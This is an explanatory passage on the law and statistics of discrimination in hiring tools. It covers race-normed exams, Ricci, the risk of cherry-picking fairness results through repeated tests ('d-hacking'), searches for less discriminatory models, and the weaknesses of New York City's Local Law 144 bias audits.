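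New York State adjusted scores by race after an exam for prison captains in January 1982. Eight of the 32 minority candidates had passed (25%), about half the rate for the other 243 candidates. Minority candidates had already sued over two earlier exams, and the state expected another lawsuit. It calculated a separate curve for minority candidates that raised their average to match that of the others, and eight more of them passed. No other candidate lost a passing grade, but promotions depended on rank, and a minority candidate now had the highest score.

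In *Bushey v. New York State Civil Service Com'n* (1983), fifteen white employees sued over what they called a "racial bonus". The federal trial court ruled for them, but the Second Circuit reversed in 1984. It held that the gap in pass rates was enough to justify a voluntary remedy, even if the state had not first shown that its exam was invalid. Otherwise, the court reasoned, employers would have to wait for a lawsuit before fixing a problem. It sent the case back to decide whether the adjustment had unnecessarily harmed the white candidates.

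In January 1985, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. In his dissent, excerpted in *Bushey v. New York State Civil Service Commission*, Justice William Rehnquist noted that the Court had never held that a state agency could decide on its own to favor minority candidates by race.

Congress ended the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The law forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. This ban covers both the norming of the aptitude test and New York's separate curve. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court decisions allowing some voluntary affirmative action still stand. Those decisions do not override an express ban on changing test results.

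### Tuning a model to meet a ratio

Developers now have many ways to raise an impact ratio. Goodman's *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability* recommends that employers assess hiring software for bias and make any necessary adjustments before using it. The type of adjustment matters because of the 1991 ban.

The simplest technique is to give each group its own cut-off, or to add points to one group's scores. Congress banned both for employment-related tests, so the ban covers résumé scores if they count as such tests. A score that decides who gets an interview serves the same purpose as a test, though a vendor might argue that its software isn't one.

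A developer can instead change the tool for everyone. Suppose the warehouse company finds that the gap between men's and women's scores comes mostly from puzzles about rotating shapes, which have little to do with supervising a warehouse. If it replaces them with the shift-planning exercise, two people who give the same answers still get the same score. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance.

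Training a model to keep the gap small lies between these two cases. The developer uses each person's race or sex during training, but the finished model doesn't receive that information when it scores an applicant, so applicants with identical résumés get identical scores. But the model may learn to award points for something that closely tracks group membership, such as attending a women's college. The result can then be nearly the same as adding points by sex, and the developer might not notice.

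The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view of all these methods. Its opinion states that even race-neutral changes are intentional discrimination if they are meant to alter the racial balance. Under that reading, removing the puzzles to help Black applicants could be illegal, even if the puzzles were useless. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that employers can face disparate-impact claims despite the opinion. The strict reading is also hard to reconcile with Title VII, which encourages employers to look for less harmful alternatives, because they can't do that without comparing the effects on each group.

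A developer is in the strongest position if it chooses between versions that predict job performance equally well and keeps the evidence that they do. Its position is weaker if it keeps giving up accuracy until the ratio reaches 0.80, because reaching that number then looks like the purpose of the change. As with a written exam, it is also safer to make the change before the next round of hiring.

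Tuning a model to a single cut-off can also leave most of the disparity in place. Suppose a developer knows that an auditor will use a cut-off of 58.75 for the warehouse test, and its revised model moves 50 of the 1,000 women from just below that score to just above it. The share of women above the cut-off rises from 45% to 50%, and the impact ratio from 0.82 to 0.91. At a cut-off of 70, the ratio is still 0.67, and an employer that interviews only people above 70 will see the same women as before.

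## Repeating the test and choosing which result to report

A company can improve its published figure without changing its tool, cut-off or metric by testing the tool again on other people and publishing the most favourable result. Each result may be accurate, but the published one is misleading if the company picked it because it was the luckiest.

Suppose a hiring tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women in the long run, so its true impact ratio is 0.70. The company tests it on a random sample of 110 men and 110 women. About 20% of samples that size would give a ratio of 0.80 or more by luck. If the company draws a new sample after every failure and stops as soon as the tool passes, it will need five samples on average. The chance of at least one pass in k independent tries is:

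1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of a pass on each try. The chance that one try fails is 1 − p, so the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k.

| Tries | Chance of at least one pass if p = 20% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

If the company instead combined its ten samples, for a total of 1,100 men and 1,100 women, the tool would pass only about 0.4% of the time. An auditor can therefore usually expose the tool with all ten samples, but has little chance with only the best one.

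The formula assumes that the tries are independent. Monthly figures are nearly independent if most applicants are new each month. Ten analyses of a single sample are not, because the luck of who was sampled affects all ten. The chance of at least one pass is therefore lower than 89%.

The company can also vary the model. If ten models all have a true ratio of 0.70 and the company tests each on its own sample of 110 men and 110 women, the best one will typically show a ratio of about 0.9. The company may sincerely believe it has found a fairer model. Developers of general AI models have a similar opportunity when they privately test many variants before one appears on a public leaderboard.

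The agencies behind the Uniform Guidelines knew about this problem in 1978. Corada's *Technical standards for criterion-related validity studies* tells employers to avoid techniques that overstate validity through "capitalization on chance", such as studying many selection procedures and relying on a few, unless they use an appropriate safeguard. This advice concerns evidence that a test predicts job performance, but the same reasoning applies to impact ratios. The issue came up in *Melendez v. Illinois Bell*, where a federal court ruled that an AT&T cognitive test was invalid and discriminatory for hiring Latinos. *Junk Science, Test Validity, and the Uniform Guidelines for Personnel Selection Procedures* (Bryant and Siegel, 2010) argues that the defense exploited the Guidelines' wording to support spurious statistical arguments.

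### D-hacking

Researchers who analyze their data in many ways and report only the analysis that reaches statistical significance are *p-hacking*. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes a counterpart in AI, *discrimination-hacking* or *d-hacking*. A developer searches through many models and picks one because it looks fair on a particular sample, although it may not be fair to people outside that sample. The term covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate manipulation.

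To show how this can happen, the researchers used 2,754 mortgage records from the Boston area and 1,000 records from a German credit dataset. They split each dataset at random ten times. Each time, they trained four common types of model on 80% of the records, using a software package that tries to equalize selection rates for men and women. They then measured the remaining gap between those rates on the other 20%. The table gives the gaps in percentage points:

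| Model type | Mortgages, average of ten splits | Mortgages, one split | German credit, average of ten splits | German credit, one split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

The "one split" columns show the split in which logistic regression, the worst type on average, had its smallest gap. In the mortgage data, its average gap was about twice as large as the others', but a developer who ran only that split would have concluded that logistic regression was the fairest of the four types.

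The German results are weaker evidence because each test set had only 200 people. If half of them were women, and a model was equally likely to select men and women, a test set that small would still typically show a gap of five or six points. The four averages differ by only about one point, so logistic regression may not be the worst type for that dataset. The mortgage test sets had about 550 people each, and a difference between 20 points and ten is harder to explain by chance.

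The researchers saw the same pattern in neural networks. Of the four they trained on the mortgage data, the one with the largest average gap (10.8 points) had the smallest gap in one split (0.7 points). They also tested a training method from Kearns and colleagues designed to protect combined groups, such as Black women. With that method, logistic regression had an average gap of 9.9 points in the German data but a gap of less than one point in the first split.

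A model's gap can also change when it assesses different people, a problem called *distribution shift*. The researchers trained models on mortgage records from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied them to a more rural part of the region. The logistic regression model's gap rose from 8.7 points to 30.6. In another experiment, the model that looked fairest in California had a gap of 3.3 points there and 11.5 in Tennessee. Testing more Californians would not have revealed this, so a vendor that sells to employers across the country could mislead them with a very large sample from one state.

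Black and colleagues point out that courts have long required workers to show that a disparity is more than chance, and argue that a company claiming its model is fair should face similar scrutiny. The argument is strong because the company controls how many times it runs the test. At a minimum, they want developers to check fairness as carefully as accuracy, by repeating the test over several splits and reporting confidence intervals. They also recommend that vendors give customers an easy way to test their own data for disparities. In addition, they propose advance plans, records of every analysis, and tests on data the developer has not seen.

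### Why companies should search anyway

Developers should be allowed to try many models, because that is also how they find less harmful ones. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) explain in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that many models can perform equally well at the same task, which computer scientists call *model multiplicity*. They conclude that if a model has a disparate impact, there is almost always a less discriminatory one that works as well. They therefore propose that a company defending a model with discriminatory effects should have to show that it made a reasonable search for alternatives before using the model.

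In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested a simple search that avoids d-hacking. They trained models on one part of their data, chose the model with the smallest gap on a second part, and measured that model's gap on a third. The final figure is a fair estimate because they did not use the third part to choose the model.

Each search compared 100 models, and the researchers repeated it 2,000 times. In a dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, searching among random forests narrowed the gap by about one percentage point and slightly improved performance. Searching among decision trees narrowed it by 4.5 points, with a small loss of performance. In the German credit data, which had far fewer records and a small gap to begin with, the search brought no reliable improvement. The chosen model turned out to have the smallest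 gap in only 0.4% to 1.8% of searches, about as often as if the developer had picked one of the 100 at random.

A selection procedure can choose men and women at equal rates and still perform better than a realistic model, though companies may object that equal rates always reduce accuracy. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 300 of the men and 200 of the women would do it well. A perfect procedure would choose those 500 people, which is 60% of the men and 40% of the women, a gap of 20 points. If it rejected 100 of the good men, both rates would be 40%, and it would still choose 80% of the good candidates and none of the bad ones. A more realistic model might choose 85% of the good candidates and 15% of the bad ones. Laufer and colleagues measure performance by subtracting a multiple of the second percentage from the first. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the realistic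 model scores 0.70 and the procedure with equal rates scores 0.80.

Their general proof shows that the trade-off is unavoidable only for models that are already extremely accurate. It does not give a company a usable alternative, because nobody knows in advance who will do the job well, and rejecting 100 good men because they are men would be illegal.

*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reviews a different concern, that model multiplicity makes decisions look arbitrary. If two equally accurate models disagree about an applicant, whether she gets the job may depend on which one the company happened to choose. But this is a reason to choose carefully, and a smaller disparity is a better basis for the choice than a random number used in training.

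Workers who sue can also search selectively. Once a tool has made its decisions, their expert can train many alternative models and present the one that would have had the smallest gap among those applicants. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that accepts exactly the good candidates in the company's old data and everyone in the new data. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new data, but it is useless for hiring. No court would accept this rule, but a complex model can memorize data in a similar way, and the court would have no unseen data to check it on. The researchers propose asking whether people could reasonably have expected the alternative to be as accurate for future applicants, with a significantly smaller gap.

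### Searching with less data and computing power

In the third step of a disparate-impact claim, the worker must identify an alternative, but the developer usually has the model, the data and the computers. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose a way to show that a better model exists without building it.

For any given gap between groups, there is a lowest prediction error that a model can achieve. A graph of those lowest errors against the gap is called a *Pareto frontier*. If the company's model is far from the frontier, the company could have had a smaller gap without any loss of performance. The usual way to find the frontier is to train many models as large as the company's, which few workers can afford. The researchers derived a formula that lets an auditor estimate it from small ones:

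lowest error = s(gap) + C₁ + C₂ ÷ N^C₃ + C₂ ÷ D^C₄

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training examples, and s is a curve with three more constants. A larger model or more data lowers the whole frontier but doesn't change its shape. The auditor trains small models with different penalties for the gap, uses their results to estimate the seven constants, and then enters N and D for the company's model. In principle, seven small models are enough. The company has to provide some test data, a small sample of its training data, and N and D.

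The evidence for this method is still limited. The researchers tested it on 10,000 artificial records, with 100 penalties and three training runs for each. The formula matched the results well for several model sizes, but the researchers did not vary the amount of data or use real records. They also found that several sets of constants fit the same results.

Cen and colleagues call the method conservative, because models better than the ones an auditor finds almost always exist. But they also suggest that the auditor might choose constants that put the curve just below all the observed results, which would make the company's model look worse. An auditor who tries several curves and reports the most damaging one is also reporting selectively. If courts do not accept the method as proof, the researchers suggest using it as grounds for asking a court to order access to the company's model and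 data, and for now this is its most useful role.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the case about a discarded promotion exam, shows why it is safer to compare models before anyone applies than after people have their results. In late 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consultant $100,000 to develop the exams. These were the results:

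| | White candidates | Black candidates | Hispanic candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the lieutenant exam | 25 of 43 (58.1%) | 6 of 19 (31.6%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Eligible for the eight vacant lieutenant jobs | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the captain exam | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| Eligible for the seven vacant captain jobs | 7 | 0 | 2 |

The impact ratios for Black candidates were 0.54 on the lieutenant exam and 0.59 on the captain exam. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. After five public meetings, the city's civil service board split two to two, so the results did not take effect. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, all with high scores, sued. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, had told the board that he studied eight to 13 hours a day and spent more than $1,000 on books and on paying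 a neighbor to record them.

The Court ruled five to four for the firefighters because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would be liable for disparate impact. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, chose this standard as a middle position. He reasoned that employers might throw out sound exams at the slightest hint of a disparity if good faith were enough, and that voluntary compliance would nearly stop if they had to be certain of a violation.

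The low ratios did not meet this standard by themselves, and the majority found no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative. The consultant had interviewed officers and watched them work before writing the questions, and the city never asked for the technical report provided for in its contract.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, would have required only "good cause to believe" that the exams would fail a test of business necessity. She thought the city had good cause. The written exam counted for 60% of the score because of a two-decade-old union contract, and the city had not closely considered whether another method would identify better officers. A witness had told the board that nearby Bridgeport gave more weight to its oral exam, and that minority firefighters held a third of the lieutenant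 and captain positions there. Ginsburg also argued that the majority's standard was hard to distinguish from requiring an employer to prove its own violation.

She was right about the burden, because an employer that wants to discard a result now has to gather evidence against its own exam, and workers who failed an earlier version could use that evidence to sue. But Kennedy had a good reason to protect people who had prepared for an exam under the city's announced rules.

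A developer that compares ten models on old records before using any of them does not take away anyone's results. A company that scores this year's applicants, dislikes the impact ratio and rescores them with another model is much closer to New Haven's position. *Ricci* limits what the company can do to those applicants, but it does not stop the company from omitting the unfavorable ratio from its audit report.

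### Plans, unseen data and run logs

To limit selective reporting, a company can file a plan with an outsider before it sees any results. The plan would specify the model, sample, period, groups and metric. If the company later finds a good reason to depart from the plan, such as a website that logged people twice, it can report the result both ways. However, companies usually have the data already and may have looked at it before writing the plan. Black and colleagues acknowledge that advance registration has important limits outside experiments. Planning a test on next year's applicants would prevent the company from seeing the data first, but it would delay the result by a year.

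Testing on data the developer has never seen offers stronger protection, because the developer can't fit its models to the people in the final test, however many it tries. Black and colleagues suggest that regulators keep confidential test populations for this purpose. The protection weakens if a company can submit a new model each time one fails. Ten bad models that each have a 20% chance of passing could again have a high chance of producing at least one pass, so the regulator would need to limit submissions or replace the data regularly. The test population must also resemble the people the tool will assess, or the test will miss gaps like the one in rural Massachusetts.

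An auditor can use a log of every run to see how many tries the company made. This would help the auditor distinguish Acme's honest judgment from Birch's convenient one. Software can keep the log automatically, but a company could still run unlogged tests on another computer. Papers such as *Fairness hacking* (2024) warn that companies can also disguise unfair models.

Logs may discourage companies from searching at all. If a court treats every rejected model with a smaller gap as proof of wrongdoing, a company's safest course is to train only one model. Treating rejected models this way would be unfair, because an honest search can miss the model that turns out to have the smallest gap. Even in the larger of Laufer and colleagues' two datasets, this happened 27% to 70% of the time, depending on the type of model and the search method. Courts and auditors should judge a company's choice by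 the results it had at the time.

An auditor that knows the number of tries can correct for them. For the tool with a true ratio of 0.70, a sample of about 420 men and 420 women reduces the chance of a lucky pass to 5% for a single try. To keep the chance at 5% over ten tries, the auditor must reduce it to about 0.5% for each try, which takes about 1,030 men and 1,030 women per try.

The correction for repeated testing has to make it harder for the tool to pass. The Bonferroni procedure, as Pittsburgh Glass Works' expert used it, would make it easier, because a gap has to be larger to count as significant. A company could then dismiss larger gaps by running more tests. With ten tests, it could dismiss any gap below 2.8 standard deviations, even though 1.96 would be significant in a single test.

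To prevent selective reporting, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) propose *multiverse analysis* in *One Model Many Scores*. This method calculates the result for every combination of reasonable choices. The warehouse company has two defensible answers to each of six questions, so it would publish all 64 ratios. If 60 of them were below 0.8, few readers would give much weight to the other four. The company could still influence the range of results by deciding which choices to include, so the auditor should be able to add others.

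## What New York City's mandatory bias audits show

Since July 2023, New York City has made employers publish the impact ratios of some of their hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, an employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The rules for this yearly *bias audit* specify some things that the Uniform Guidelines leave to employers, including which groups to compare. But employers and vendors still have wide discretion over the data, and often over whether the law applies to them.

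### What an audit must contain

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, revised its draft rules twice before adopting them in April 2023. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic groups, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median, which the rules call the *scoring rate*. The employer has to post the rates, the ratios and the numbers of applicants on its website. It also has to explain where the data came from and give the date it began using the tool.

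The rules include a made-up example of an employer that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the Hispanic men, 75% score above the median, compared with 25% of the Asian women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.33. Those groups contain only 16 men and 12 women, so luck might explain part of the gap. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so under it the employer could keep using the tool even if 100 times as many applicants had produced the same result. The agency's FAQ, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

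The auditor must normally use *historical data*, which come from real use of the tool. Several employers may pool their data. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum for each employer's share of the data, and the employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs.

Suppose nine employers each use the same tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and it passes 50% of the men and 48% of the women. A tenth employer uses it on 100 men and 100 women, and it passes 50 of the men and 25 of the women. The pooled impact ratio is 0.95, and all ten employers can publish it, although the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.50. The tenth employer barely affects the pooled ratio because its applicants make up about 1% of the total. Pooling can also mislead in a different way, through Simpson's paradox.

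An employer with too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit" may use *test data*, which means any data other than historical data. The quoted phrase is hard to apply because significance describes a gap between groups, and an audit of a perfectly fair tool should not find a significant gap however much data it uses. DCWP presumably meant enough data to detect a gap, but it set no minimum and left the decision to the auditor. It also set no standards for test data, "to allow for flexibility". The published summary only has to explain why the auditor did not use historical data and where the test data came from.

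The auditor is not allowed to guess anyone's race or sex, for example from a surname. This removes a choice a company could exploit, because wrong guesses tend to shrink the measured disparity. Suppose a tool passes 50% of group X and 30% of group Y, so the ratio of their pass rates is 0.60. If the groups are the same size and software assigns 20% of each group to the other, the pass rates appear to be 46% and 34%, and the ratio rises to 0.74.

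Because of the ban, the ratios leave out anyone who doesn't state their race or sex. DCWP's answers also appear to let an employer use test data if it has never asked applicants for this information. A company with a million applicants and no record of their race might therefore never have to audit its tool's results for those applicants.

The auditor may also leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though a group that size can include thousands of people at a large employer. The city's 2% rule is still better than the one in the Uniform Guidelines, because the employer has to publish the auditor's reason for the omission along with the group's size and selection rate, which let readers calculate the ratio themselves.

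### Which employers have to comply

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

Suppose an employer gives a résumé score 40% of the weight in its decision, a recruiter's rating another 40%, and references 20%. The score doesn't outweigh every other factor, so the employer can conclude that it needs no audit. But if the recruiter rates nearly everyone "good" and the references are all positive, the score determines almost every outcome. An employer that doesn't want to publish its ratios can also reduce the score's official weight from 45% to 40% without changing who gets the job.

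The definition also requires that a computer helped choose the tool's inputs and how much each one counts. If the warehouse company's reasoning test just adds up correct answers, it is probably outside the law, whatever its impact ratio. The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific position, so software that searches a résumé database and shows a recruiter 70 men and 30 women would not need an audit.

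For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024 about how the law was working. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. They also noted that two employers could use the same vendor's model and reach different conclusions about whether the law covered them. The interviews are good evidence of how auditors and their clients read the rules, but some auditors declined to take part, and companies that never hired an auditor would have been hard to reach.

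Lucas Wright and colleagues searched systematically for documents that the law requires and found 13 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Their 2024 paper coined the term *null compliance* for the result. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, reports that Wright's team warned against treating the small number as proof that employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may be violating the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may not use such a tool. An outsider can't tell which, because the law doesn't require employers to publish a decision that they are exempt.

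### What employers published

In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues published the most thorough study of the audits. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites because they knew of no public collection of the reports. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports from 31 organizations. They counted 116 separate audits in these reports, since one report can cover several tools or jobs.

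The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use applicant tracking software, according to an industry survey. That comparison exaggerates the shortfall, since the law doesn't cover much of this software and some of the companies may not hire in New York. Employers also sometimes replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so anyone who hadn't saved a copy lost access to the earlier results.

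Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers could not identify the type of data in the other 9%. Some of the test data had little or no connection to the tool. In at least one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. On average, half of every group will get a random number above the median, so with enough numbers the impact ratios will be close to 1.0, even for a tool that rejected every woman. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

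Historical data had problems too. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. The researchers also found what they call *silent duplicates*, identical results that appeared more than once without explanation. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some underlying analyses of tools from HireVue, which sells interview and assessment software. All the duplicates the researchers found were in audits by DCI Consulting.

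Pooled data, which the law allows, could explain these matches, though the researchers could not establish the cause of every match. Because of the duplicates, a job seeker who compares two employers may unknowingly be looking at data on the same applicants twice. The 116 audits also contain less independent evidence than 116 audits of separate data would.

### How to read the ratios

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright's team had found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8 in a smaller collection of 386. The two findings are compatible because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If 4% of ratios are below 0.8 and each audit has 20 ratios that vary independently, about 56% of audits will have at least one low ratio.

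The 53% figure therefore doesn't show that half of the tools discriminate. Many of the groups are small, and the highest rate in an audit may be high by chance. Gerchick and colleagues also treated the ratios for sex, race and their combinations as separate sets, and found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of the sets. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a nonwhite group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. The other 59% showed no clear pattern, roughly as expected if chance produced many of the low ratios.

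Auditors didn't agree on how to calculate the ratio. The city's definition divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio can exceed 1.0, but 54% of the audits reported at least one that did. One auditor seems to have chosen its comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data. This is a sensible way to avoid basing the ratios on a tiny group, but it makes the report hard to compare with others.

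For two tools, a higher ratio meant a worse outcome. One of them looks for plagiarism in job applicants' answers, so the "selected" applicants are the ones it flags. Suppose such a tool flags 2% of group X and 6% of group Y. The formula gives group X a ratio of 0.33 and group Y a ratio of 1.0, which makes group X look disadvantaged even though the tool flags group Y three times as often. Gerchick and colleagues left both tools out of their analysis of the ratios.

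Some companies drew conclusions that their data could not support. One audit based entirely on test data came with a dashboard that marked every result green. Another auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic information was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on anything.

### People of unknown race or sex

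In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for at least some applicants. In several, it was missing for more than half. Employers must publish how many people the calculations exclude for this reason, and Gerchick and colleagues used that number to estimate how far each ratio could be from its true value.

Take a group with n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and suppose that x other applicants did not give their race or sex. If all x of them belonged to the group, it would have n + x applicants. The tool might have rejected all of the extra people or selected all of them, so the group's selection rate would lie between these limits:

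lowest rate = s ÷ (n + x)

highest rate = (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Dividing each limit by the highest published rate of any group gives a range for the impact ratio. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 women, the highest rate for any group was also 50%, and 50 people did not state their sex. The published ratio for women is 1.0. The range is:

lowest ratio = (50 ÷ 150) ÷ 0.5 = 0.67

highest ratio = (100 ÷ 150) ÷ 0.5 = 1.33

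The published figure of 1.0 is therefore compatible with a clear failure of the four-fifths rule. A ratio of 1.33 would mean that women had the highest rate, so the city's formula would give men a ratio of 0.75.

The range is wider for small groups. If an audit covers three Native Hawaiians, one of whom the tool selected, and ten people of unknown race, the published ratio for Native Hawaiians is 0.67 when the highest group's selection rate is 50%. Their true ratio could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1.69, so the published ratio is almost uninformative.

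These ranges illustrate the uncertainty and are not strict limits. The method keeps the highest rate fixed, but that rate could change if some of the unknown people belong to the group that has it. It is also very unlikely that all the unknown people belong to one group. The researchers acknowledge this and tried a second assumption. The table compares the two assumptions and applies each to the 50 people in the example, supposing half of the applicants who stated their sex were women.

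| Assumption about the unknown people | Range for women in the example | Published ratios that could be below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All belong to the group in question | 0.67 to 1.33 | 70% |
| They divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants | 0.80 to 1.20 | 28% |

The first assumption is a worst case. The second is more realistic about who the missing people are, but its lower limit is still calculated as if the tool rejected all of them. If the tool treated unknown women the same way as known women, the ratio would not change. Both percentages also include ratios already below 0.8 as published. Neither percentage estimates how many tools have an adverse impact.

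Gerchick and colleagues preferred the first assumption, partly because earlier research suggested that people with missing data probably differ from the rest. This is plausible because applicants who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race. But readers could easily mistake the 70% figure for a finding about the tools, and 28% is already high enough to show that the published ratios are unreliable.

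Employers could narrow the range without asking applicants for more information, because they know whether the tool selected each applicant. If the employer in the example reported that the tool selected 40 of the 50 unknown people, at most ten of them could be rejected women. With the highest rate still fixed at 50%, the range would shrink to between 0.91 and 1.29. The city's rules require audits to report only the number of people who don't give their race or sex, and the researchers recommend including their selection rates too.

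### What the rules allowed

Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of what they found to violations of the law. The city's rules permit most of the practices that made the audits uninformative:

| Practice | What the rules provide | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing to use a tool with a ratio below 0.8 | No minimum ratio and no required response | Legal under Local Law 144 |
| Publishing pooled results with little of the employer's own data | The employer must contribute its data if it has any, but there is no minimum share | Legal |
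| Omitting the job for which the employer used the tool (62% of audits) | The job is not on the list of required details | Legal |
| Replacing last year's report with a new one | The employer must post its most recent results | Legal |
| Using random numbers as scores | There are no standards for test data, but a scoring rate must use scores that the tool calculated | Doubtful |
| Posting no audit | The duty depends on how the employer uses the tool | Impossible to judge from outside |
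| Omitting the date of first use (86% of audits) | The employer must post this date | Violation, unless the date is elsewhere on the employer's site |
| Failing to repeat the audit after a year | The employer may not keep using the tool | Violation, if the employer still uses it |

The last row is hard to check. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools. Some of the 2024 reports also appeared to use data from the same period as the year before. According to DCWP's answers, the law has no specific requirement about which historical data to use, so reusing the same data may be legal too.

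Birch, the hypothetical company that chose its method after seeing the results, could easily comply with Local Law 144. It could calculate its ratios for several periods, choose the period with the best results and give a plausible reason for the choice. If it disliked the first audit, it could commission a second. The rules don't limit the number of audits, and the employer has to post only the most recent one. Gerchick and colleagues report that some auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues worried about this kind of cherry-picking.

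### The case for the law

Defenders of Local Law 144 can point out that very little data was public before it existed. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers are supposed to keep records of their impact for inspectors, but they don't have to publish them. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law a first in the nation. The law produced what appears to be the first sizable public collection of impact ratios for hiring software in use.

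Those figures are also more detailed than the Guidelines require. Employers have to report results for combinations of race and sex, so good averages for women and for Black applicants can no longer hide poor results for Black women. They also have to publish the number of people in each group, so readers can calculate whether a gap is statistically significant. Gerchick and colleagues could estimate the effect of missing data only because the law required employers to disclose how much was missing.

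In DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, a member of the public commenting on the draft rules argued that the city was focusing on the wrong problem. He wrote that a human recruiter glances at a résumé for ten seconds and keeps no record of why the applicant failed. This is a fair objection to treating human judgment as the safe alternative, but not to auditing software. It suggests that the city should ask for the same figures when people do the screening.

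Employers may have reported their figures more honestly because the law set no passing ratio. More than half of the audits contained a ratio below 0.8, and employers might have published far fewer of these audits if a low ratio had forced them to drop the tool. A passing ratio would also have given companies a stronger reason to declare themselves exempt. Some pressure to reach 0.8 remained, however. In nine of the interviews that Groves and colleagues conducted, auditors described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy their clients.

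Groves and colleagues argue that the law relies too heavily on transparency. It assumes that job seekers will read the audits, that employers will worry about their reputations, and that vendors will improve their tools in response. Reading the audits is a lot to expect of someone who needs a job, especially since employers put the reports in different parts of their websites. An applicant who finds one may learn how a tool treated other companies' applicants. The law has given researchers useful data, but there is little evidence so far that it protects applicants.

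### Enforcement

Employers that break the law face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study, they knew of no case in which DCWP had taken action. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review concluding that DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective.

DCWP examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned the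 quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the posting of results. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and has an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main points.

The 17 cases are possible violations, and nobody has established how many were real. But the sample probably understates the problem, because all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. It excludes any employer that should have published one and didn't.

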